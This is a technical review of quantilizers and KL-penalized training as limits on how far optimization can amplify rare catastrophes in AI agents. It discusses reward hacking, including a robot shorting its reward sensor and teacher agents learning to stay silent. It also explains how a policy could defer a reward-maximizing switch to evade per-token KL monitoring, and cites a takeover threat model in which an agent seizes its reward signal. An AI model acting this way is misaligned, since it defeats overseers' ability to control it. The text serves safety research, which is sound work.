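Choosing whole plans avoids compounding but takes far more computation for equally strong selection. With q = 0.01 and about 1/q samples per choice, a stepwise agent scores about 300 options over three steps, while an agent choosing whole plans would have to score about a million. For ten steps, the numbers are about 1,000 options and 10²⁰ plans. The number of whole plans needed for n steps grows as q⁻ⁿ, as does the stepwise agent's worst-case amplification. An agent could instead sample only 100 whole plans, with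 amplification limited to a factor of 100, but its selection over a long task would then be weak.

Each plan is also harder to score than a single action, since the agent must predict what would happen until the end. Because events may not go as predicted, a useful plan must specify an action for every situation that might arise, which makes it a policy. Even a tiny world with 25 situations and five actions has 5²⁵ fixed policies, or about 300 million billion.

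An agent could try to avoid this by drawing a good plan, carrying out the first step, and then drawing a new plan from the top 1% of those still available. But the guarantee for whole plans holds only if the agent sticks to the plan it drew, because every new draw can multiply probabilities by another factor of 100.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control*, proposed in 2018, avoids searching through policies by assuming more about how harm arises. It models the world as a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Every state has a known reward and may also have a hidden, nonnegative penalty. Rewards and penalties add up over time, with later ones usually counting for less.

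Kosoy treats the choice of policy as a game against an adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary then picks the penalties, subject to the condition that their average under the base policy is at most 1. The agent receives its average reward minus η times its average penalty, where η is a positive number that sets how much the hidden penalties matter. The adversary's best reply is to put the whole penalty on the state that the agent has made most over-represented compared with the base. The agent therefore maximizes

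average reward − η · (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the base's time in it).

This measure penalizes the indebted trader. If a crash is represented as a state and the agent reaches it 10,000 times as often as γ does, the agent loses at least 10,000η, whether it got there through one bold choice or many small ones. If the agent enters a state that γ never enters, the loss has no limit.

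Such a policy is much easier to compute. An agent can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description, so this form of quantilization is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The policy doesn't need a memory of past states and actions. If rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step, it can also use the same rule at all times. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to randomize, and it can depend on where the agent starts, since the starting point affects how often γ visits each state.

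Kosoy's results assume that harm depends on individual states. In Taylor's share-trading example, harm depends on the whole history of trades, so the state would have to record that history. Twenty trades have about a million possible histories, and the number doubles with each further trade, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states doesn't help. The results also assume that the agent knows how the world works and how often the base visits each state. They limit harm only relative to the base, so a long deployment still carries risk.

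### Quantilizing when the reward signal is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related agent that makes one lasting choice. In the paper's model, some states are *corrupt*, meaning that the reward the agent observes there differs from the true one. For example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

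The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays. The base distribution is therefore uniform over states and is not based on human behaviour.

The guarantee needs three main assumptions: at most a share f of the states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the third assumption means that at least half the states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth have at least 0.9, and so on.

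At least a share 1 − δ of the states then reach the threshold. In the worst case all the corrupt states are among them and are truly worth nothing, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise it receives at least δ at every step. Its average true reward is thus at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)),

which is largest at δ = 1 − √f. The *regret*, which is the average reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is then at most

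1 − (1 − √f)².

| Share of corrupt states, f | Best threshold, δ | Largest chance of choosing a corrupt state | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

An ordinary reward maximizer can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. The quantilizing agent's regret limit depends on the square root of f, so making corrupt states a hundred times rarer lowers the limit only about tenfold. At f = 0.1%, the agent may have up to a 3.2% chance of settling in a corrupt state, about 32 times the chance under a random choice. This is the p/q limit with p = f and q = √f.

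The result is about wasted effort more than catastrophe, because the agent can lose at most 1 per step and the assumptions ensure it can leave any state. If some corrupt states were irreversible disasters, the agent would enter them during its initial tour of every state.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the quantilizing agent in a small grid world with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected, because it makes a single random draw and keeps the result.

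With one goal, the average ranged from 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 to 0.05 at a threshold of 0.8. Empty tiles were worth 0.1, so the stated rule leaves the same two tiles to choose from at all three thresholds tested, and an even choice between them would average 0.45. Something else, perhaps an implementation detail, must have affected the one-goal runs.

In most real tasks an agent can't collect rewards by standing still, so the paper also describes a version that chooses among policies. This agent groups policies by the states that supply their rewards, keeps the groups from overlapping, and favours policies that draw on many states. Sampling evenly from the high-scoring policies would not be enough, because if there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, most of those policies may get their reward from it. The agent must estimate the value of every policy that assigns fixed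 action probabilities to each state, and Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use because of the data, memory and computation it needs. Its guarantee is also weaker in most environments, because an agent that spends much of its time travelling collects only a little reward from any one state.

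## What a KL limit allows

The p/q limit holds because a quantilizer caps every density ratio. A KL limit restricts only the average log ratio, so a policy can make one action enormously more likely than the base distribution does if it takes that action only some of the time.

To find the worst case, suppose a policy π causes catastrophes at rate x, compared with p for the base distribution γ. Sort the actions into two groups, the catastrophe set C and everything else. The KL divergence then splits exactly into

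KL(π‖γ) = x·ln(x/p) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) + R,

where R measures how much π changes the relative frequencies of actions inside each group. R is never negative, and it is zero when π multiplies all the catastrophic actions by one factor and all the harmless ones by another. Every policy within K nats of the base therefore satisfies

x·ln(x/p) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ K,

and some policy attains the largest x that this inequality permits. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, uses the same reduction to two outcomes.

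The inequality has no tidy solution for x, but a rougher version does. The main term on the left is x·ln(1/p), and the remaining terms add up to at least −ln 2, so

x ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

If the base probability p of a catastrophic action is one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8. By the rough limit, the policy's probability of taking that action is at most 12% with a KL limit of one nat and 77% with ten nats. The exact limits are 9.5% and 76%.

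| Catastrophe rate, p = 10⁻⁶ | Amplification factor | KL divergence needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 9.5% | 95,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6.2 |
| 76% | 760,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

The first thousandfold increase in the probability of catastrophe adds only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. Large ratios add little because the divergence takes their logarithm and weights it by how often the policy takes the action. In the 9.5% row, each catastrophic action is about 95,000 times as likely as under γ, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 11.5. But the policy takes such actions only 9.5% of the time, so they contribute about 1.09 nats. The harmless actions, each slightly less likely than under γ, bring the total down to 1 nat.

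Under a KL limit, a safer base distribution lowers the worst-case rate of catastrophic actions only a little. If p, the base probability of such an action, falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the worst-case rate under a one-nat limit falls from 9.5% to 4.3%, whereas a quantilizer's would fall by a factor of a million.

A designer could try to compensate with a very small KL limit. To guarantee a catastrophe rate of at most one in 10,000, as a 0.01-quantilizer does when p is one in a million, the limit must be about 0.00036 nats. If scores under γ are normally distributed, a policy within K nats of γ can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which here is less than 0.03, compared with about 2.7 for the 0.01-quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from γ is 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow a catastrophe rate as high as 38%.

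What a KL limit allows also depends on whether it applies per token or on average over prompts. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 5 nats over a 500-token response, enough for a catastrophe rate of 41%. If the limit applies to the average over all prompts, a policy with an average of about one nat could match the base on 93% of prompts and cause a catastrophe every time on the other 7%.

### Four limits that one quantilizer satisfies

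A quantilizer with q = 1/e (about 0.37) makes every action it keeps 2.72 times as likely as under γ, so its KL divergence from γ is exactly one nat. Its chi-squared divergence from γ is the base-weighted average of the squared density ratio, minus one, which equals 1/q − 1, or 1.72. Its total variation distance from γ, the most by which the probability of any set of actions changes, is 0.63, because the quantilizer discards 63% of γ's probability.

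Each of these four numbers could serve as a limit on other policies. The worst catastrophe rate is p times the largest ratio under the first limit, and at most p + 0.63 under the last. For chi-squared, let ρ(a) be the density ratio of action a, and let 1_C(a) equal 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for the rest. With both averages taken under γ,

x − p = average of (1_C − p)·(ρ − 1).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the square of an average product to the product of the average squares. The average of (1_C − p)² is p(1 − p), and the average of (ρ − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence χ², so

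x ≤ p + √(p(1 − p)·χ²).

| Limit | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 2.72 | 0.27% | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |
| Chi-squared at most 1.72 | 4.2% | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| KL at most 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Total variation at most 0.63 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

The quantilizer satisfies all four limits and never exceeds the value in the first row. The other rows are higher because their limits also allow policies that concentrate on C. For a single rare action of base probability δ, Russo proves the general pattern under a fixed budget. As δ shrinks, the highest probability a policy can give that action shrinks in proportion to √δ under a chi-squared limit, but much more slowly, in proportion to 1/log(1/δ), under a KL limit.

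The first three limits belong to one family. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows without limit. For a quantilizer, all of these equal log(1/q), so one nat is a fair common budget. A Rényi limit of ε nats implies

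x ≤ (e^ε · p)^((α − 1)/α).

With a limit of one nat and p = 1 in a million, this gives about 7 in 100,000 at order 4 and about 1 in 100,000 at order 10. A designer can therefore get closer to the quantilizer's guarantee by choosing a higher order.

Another weakness of a total variation limit, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out, is that it allows actions that are impossible under the base, which a KL limit rules out. The best policy under a total variation limit also moves probability only to the highest-scoring actions, even when the base is perfectly trustworthy.

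The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters. Some training algorithms, such as TRPO, limit KL(γ‖π) instead of KL(π‖γ). Russo explains that this version mainly penalizes a policy for dropping actions the base used to take. A limit of one nat on it would allow a catastrophe rate of 63% and would not rule out actions the base never takes.

### What the penalized optimum does

These worst cases assume that the policy spends its whole budget on catastrophes. Training under a KL penalty spends it on score, so the result depends on how catastrophic actions score. Adding up the exact solution from the first section over the set C gives

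amplification factor = E[exp(U/β) | C] / E[exp(U/β)],

where both averages are under γ, and the one on top covers only catastrophic actions.

The most dangerous proxy score gives every catastrophe a 1 and everything else a 0. For p = one in a million, the formula gives:

| Penalty weight β | Amplification factor | Catastrophe rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
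| 0.1 | 21,600 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.072 | 500,000 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 998,000 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the agent from causing occasional catastrophes to causing one almost every time. Catastrophe and non-catastrophe are equally likely at β = 1/ln(1/p), which for p = one in a trillion is 0.036, only half the earlier value. This score also produces the worst case in the previous tables, a catastrophe rate of 9.5% at one nat from the base, when β ≈ 0.0865.

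*SAGE* (2026), a paper on guiding long chains of reasoning, contains a related bound for scores between 0 and some maximum Umax. If γ earns a score above zero with probability s, the total variation distance between the penalized optimum and γ is at most

(exp(Umax/β) − 1)·s.

*SAGE* treats this as a drawback, since training can do little with successes that the base almost never produces. This also protects against rare catastrophes, but the protection disappears quickly as β falls, because the exponential reaches a million by β = 0.072.

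Harmless actions usually score well too, which leaves less probability for catastrophes. Suppose 1% of γ consists of harmless actions that also score 1. The catastrophe rate then stays below one in 10,000 however small β becomes, as it would with a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound holds only if catastrophes score no higher than the best harmless actions. If catastrophes score 1.5 instead of 1, their rate at β = 0.05 is 69%.

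When catastrophes score low, the penalized optimum suppresses them. If they score 0 and everything else scores 1, then at β = 0.1 their rate falls from one in a million to about one in 22 billion. But a low average score for catastrophes does not guarantee suppression, because the formula averages exponentials of the scores. Suppose catastrophes are the earlier mix of 99% blunders and 1% schemes, and blunders score 0, schemes 1 and all harmless actions 0.5. At β = 0.5 the total catastrophe rate falls by about 60%, although schemes become 2.7 times as common. At β = 0.109 the total returns to the base rate, and at β = 0.05 it is 220 times the base rate, with schemes making up almost all of it. A developer who checked only the strongly penalized policy at β = 0.5 would conclude that training makes the system safer.

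A bounded score gives the penalized optimum a worst-case guarantee of its own. If all scores lie between Umin and Umax, no action can become more than

exp((Umax − Umin)/β)

times as likely as under γ. For scores between 0 and 1, β = 0.217 gives a cap of 100, the same as a 0.01-quantilizer's. At β = 0.05 the cap is 485 million and no longer useful. It also applies to the exact optimum, which actual training may not reach.

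### Heavy-tailed scores

If the score has no upper limit, the cap disappears, and the result depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare under γ. A score is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit then does not bound the average score. For any heavy-tailed score with a finite average under γ, any target M and any KL limit ε above zero, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

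The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, keeping the relative frequencies on each side of the threshold unchanged. Because each of those scores is more than t, and they now occur c/t of the time, the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·ln(1/P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t grows. An example with c = 10 compares a heavy tail, P(U > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, P(U > t) = e^(−t):

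| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Amplification, heavy tail | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 million | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 trillion | 0.0003 | 10 |

In every row, the average score rises by at least about 10. With the heavy tail, a more extreme threshold gives the same gain for less KL divergence. The policy behaves like γ almost all the time and very occasionally takes an action with an extremely high score. If those actions are catastrophic, catastrophes become rarer from row to row, but their amplification factor grows.

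The penalized problem fails similarly. When the score U is heavy-tailed, E[exp(U/β)] is infinite for every penalty weight β, so no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem from distributions of scores to language models. A model writes by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so they can reweight whole texts by score and derive the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy score grows without limit while their KL divergence from the base goes to zero and their true utility ends up no higher than the base's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name can mislead, because the theorem shows only that the optimization fails to improve true utility,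 and whether it also does damage depends on what the highest-scoring texts are. The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post presenting the result, describes independence as the weakest assumption of the earlier argument that the result replaced.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a trained policy's score and KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly with real gains in utility. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit. A policy could then raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, but it would have to either exploit less often or accept lower quality the rest of the time. Once the average score is large, lowering quality reduces the score less than exploiting less often does, so they expect true utility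 to end up near the base policy's.

They also show that the problem isn't specific to KL. A quantilizer samples from γ conditional on U being at least t. If the error is independent of true utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected true utility returns to γ's average as t grows, because very high scores are almost always due to error. A quantilizer with a tiny q would therefore gain almost nothing over sampling from γ.

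Clipping the score prevents the infinite case but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to reduce its largest losses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism by making a reward model's scores heavy-tailed. They raised each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which made the extremes larger without changing the ranking of responses. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base, while the training score generally kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the ratings typically rose and levelled off. The comparison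 used the same penalty weight throughout, and a given policy's Rényi divergence never decreases with the order, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than its different shape.

### Why light tails are not enough

The results for light-tailed scores look much better at first. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average of such a score. They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the penalized optimum reaches arbitrarily high true utility as β approaches zero.

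The most important assumption is that the error X is independent of true utility V. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Under independence, exp(X/β) has the same average at every level of V, so it cancels, and the policy reweights V exactly as if the score had no error. Actions with terrible true utility would become rarer. But the strategy that crashes the market has a huge positive error because its true utility is terrible, so assuming independence excludes the kind of catastrophe that selection is most likely to amplify.

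The weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of true utility, V, does not guarantee that utility keeps improving with selection. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard bell curve, and the error follows a wide bell curve when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre actions with large positive errors. The paper gives the resulting utility as 0 in the limit. The correct value appears to be 1, because actions with V near 1 need slightly less error to reach the same score. Either way, utility stops improving however hard the agent selects.

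The same thing can happen to catastrophes. If the scores of catastrophic and harmless actions both follow bell curves, with means μ_C and μ_H and standard deviations σ_C and σ_H, then for small p the amplification factor is roughly

exp((μ_C − μ_H)/β + (σ_C² − σ_H²)/(2β²)),

as long as the catastrophe rate itself stays small. The difference in means is divided by β and the difference in variances by β², so the variances win when the penalty is weak. Suppose catastrophes score one unit lower on average but have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. At β = 1 the policy causes about 30% fewer catastrophes than the base. At β = 0.25 it causes about 400 times as many, and at β = 0.2 a base rate of one in a million becomes about 4%. No heavy tail is involved.

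Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the corresponding condition for right and wrong answers under best-of-N selection. If wrong answers score lower on average but their scores vary more, increasing N improves accuracy at first but eventually ruins it. Scores from real reward models were consistent with their predictions. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that normally distributed errors can make the selected answer worse than a random one if the errors are largest for the worst answers. In one simulation where selection failed, the score still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time, so measuring its accuracy on ordinary comparisons would not have revealed the problem.

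### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores had a distribution close to a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a base policy.

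Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only modestly better than ordinary text and was very unlikely under Llama, with a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the base but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that both reward models look light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the models' errors are light-tailed too. Earlier work had nevertheless found that strong optimization against reward models reduces true performance, and they think this happens because error and utility are not independent.

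Results for newer models are mostly similar. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that the upper tail of reward scores on model-written answers closely follows a bell curve across various prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is why they had to create heavy tails artificially. Gui and colleagues looked directly for cases where stronger selection made answers worse, using public data on five tasks with several reward models, and found few, all in code generation.

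Estimates of tail shape are fragile, however. Zhou (2026) notes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates held steady as the cut-off for the tail changed. Zhou's own data come from toxicity classifiers rather than reward models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference almost vanished. In another analysis, a very heavy tail came from the classifier's scores piling up near their maximum of 1, and it disappeared after Zhou rescaled them.

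Sample size is a more basic obstacle for rare catastrophes. Gui and colleagues prove that the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect on best-of-N until N approaches 1/δ. Their real data had 32 answers per prompt. Even a sample of 16,000 texts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event. A bell curve that fits the observed scores is therefore weak evidence about the score of an unsampled catastrophe.

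Deliberate search can find reward model errors that random sampling misses. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a top-ranked reward model scores some optimized gibberish well above GPT-5's answers, although it gives random tokens low scores. A KL limit should work well against gibberish that is as improbable under the base as the sequence Kwa and colleagues found, because each nat of KL divergence allows only a small probability of producing it. The limit is much weaker against a harmful action described in fluent, ordinary language. If the base produces that action once in a million responses, the policy can take it every time with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

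## When the base policy is a learned imitation

The limits described so far are all relative to the base distribution γ. For a language model, γ is a network's estimate of how people write, learned from a finite number of examples. It can differ on rare actions from τ, the policy the demonstrators follow. If τ gives a catastrophic action probability zero but γ gives it a probability of one in a million, then p is one in a million, and selection can increase it.

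### Why the two tails differ

Training adjusts the imitator to give high probability to what the demonstrators did, which amounts to minimizing KL(τ‖γ). If the imitator moves a small share ε of its probability to actions the demonstrators never take, and otherwise copies them perfectly, this divergence is only −ln(1 − ε), or about ε nats. But if it gives zero probability to something the demonstrators do even once in a million times, the divergence is infinite. A good predictor therefore keeps some probability on every action that its training data doesn't rule out, and in an unfamiliar situation the data rules out very little.

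A language model can state falsehoods that the people who wrote its training data never stated, because it has to spread some probability over facts it hasn't seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a well-calibrated model must state some falsehoods even if its training data contain no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, the rate of falsehoods is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces this estimate to Alan Turing's method for estimating the total probability of outcomes that haven't yet appeared in a sample.

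An imitator can also give rare actions too little probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that language models of the time gave too little probability to rare well-formed sequences and too much to rare ill-formed ones. An imitator with similar errors could do the harm that people occasionally do less often than they do, but also do kinds of harm that people never do.

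### Two small divergences and an infinite one

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, analyzes this problem for KL-regularized policies. It starts with an example in which the trusted demonstrator's coin (τ) never lands heads, while the imitator's coin (γ) and the trained policy's coin (π) both land heads 1% of the time. KL(τ‖γ) is then about 0.01 nats and KL(π‖γ) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes produces heads and τ never does.

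KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so A can be close to B and B close to C while A is far from C. Imitation learning makes KL(τ‖γ) small and the penalty keeps KL(π‖γ) small, but neither limits KL(π‖τ), which is the divergence the designers care about. In the one-in-a-million case, the imitator is a millionth of a nat from the demonstrators, yet a policy one nat from the imitator can take the catastrophic action 9.5% of the time.

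### A program that waits for something new

The paper's main theorem bears on whether a better imitator and more data could solve the problem. It concerns the best imitator imaginable, an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction that no real computer could run. Its prediction is a weighted average over every computer program that could be generating the demonstrators' actions. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of its length, then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts.

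Take any program that has predicted the demonstrators well so far, and choose an event E that has never happened in the agent's history. The paper's example of an event is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Now write a second program that copies the first until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target. The second program is longer than the first by at most

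Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(s) bits,

where K(·) is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, U is the reward function, and s is a number that tells the search when to stop. The constant d covers the code for the search itself, and the paper describes it as small.

The second program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Until E happens, both make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between them. Every program has a counterpart of this kind. When E finally happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that predict the demonstrators will start maximizing reward. The reward-seeking policy can then make no course of action more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so its KL divergence from the imitator is at most

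Δ · ln 2 nats,

which is about 0.69 nats per bit. The cost depends only on the length of the description, and it doesn't matter how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent runs afterwards. The agent can also copy the imitator at no cost until E happens and save its whole budget for that moment.

If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would require 13.9 nats. A realistic description would probably be much longer. At 1,000 bits, the switch would require 693 nats, far more than a developer would allow for a single chat reply. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much in about 70,000 tokens.

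More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. As the history grows, the simplest of these events takes longer to describe, but the paper proves that its description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events such as reaching a certain time step. Reaching step one trillion, for example, is easy to describe but can't have happened any earlier. Such an event may be so far off, though, that an agent with a limited lifetime might never reach it. As a practical comparison, the paper cites self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

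The paper assumes rather than proves that the reward-seeking policy is harmful. Its reason is that a capable enough agent could get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal and stopping people from interfering. If that assumption holds and training can find the policy, quantilizers face the problem too. With Δ = 20 and a reward-seeking policy that always ends in catastrophe, p is at least about one in a million once E has happened, however careful the demonstrators were. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole plans could then cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 attempts. Quantilizing still raises the probability of catastrophe by a factor of at most 1/q, but that factor applies to the imitator's p rather than the demonstrators'.

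### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, the researchers trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and plain Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier rated how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

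The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Weaker penalties stopped constraining the agent once it found a rewarding enough strategy, and penalties strong enough to constrain it stopped it from learning at all. They then built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

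The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation has room for many more empty exchanges than real ones. The 20-nat agents used much of their KL budget early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying quiet added little to the KL divergence. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. The 10-nat agents used almost all of their budget trying to establish silence, but they did so less reliably and didn't have enough budget to change the spacing.

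GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the more heavily optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

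If a policy always produces a certain kind of conversation and stays within 10 nats of the base, the base must produce that kind with probability at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data repeatedly said nothing to a student who had just written something like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

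The inference is reasonable, but nobody counted the silent teachers. The figure of 22,000 also assumes that the agent produces such conversations every time, and the 10-nat agents were only moderately successful at staying silent. If an agent produced them half the time, 10 nats would be enough even for a base rate of one in two billion. If an agent used 20 nats and was silent every time, the base rate would be at least one in 485 million.

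The experiment clearly supports one step of the argument: reward training can find a simple behaviour that the imitator rarely shows and then keep it up with little added KL penalty. It gives weaker support to the claim that the demonstrators wouldn't behave this way, which depends on the guess about the training data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple. Silence is simple, but not because it scores well. The worst outcome was a rude teacher, which is not a catastrophe. The experiment also didn't involve an unprecedented event or compare imitators trained on different amounts of data, so the prediction that more data barely helps remains untested.

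### Total budgets and per-token budgets

The researchers also retrained the agents for conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL allowance per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, because more of each conversation took place after the switch to silence. By this measure, the smaller allowance per token did not bring the agents' behaviour closer to Mixtral's.

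A developer who monitors only the average KL divergence per token could easily miss such a switch. If the switch adds 10 nats once, it raises the average by 0.039 nats per token over 256 tokens, 0.02 over 512, and 0.0001 over 100,000. The average looks more normal as the task gets longer, even if the agent spends almost the whole task doing something the demonstrators would never do. The paper therefore advises developers to think in terms of total KL divergence.

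By the same arithmetic, a fixed penalty that prevents a switch in a short conversation can permit it in a long one. Suppose β = 0.1 and switching to a new behaviour adds 10 nats of KL divergence, so the agent loses 1 unit of reward once. If the new behaviour earns an extra 0.1 units per exchange, it makes up that loss after ten exchanges, and every later exchange is a net gain. A fixed budget for total divergence doesn't have this weakness, but it leaves less room for useful changes as tasks get longer.

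### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed this pessimistic imitator for other purposes in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They adapted the idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes a reward-seeking agent that consults a mentor less and less often.

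The pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action with the leftover probability.

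Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent's tastes. After 1,000 steps, the true probability of one particular recommendation was 22%, estimates from the plausible models ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

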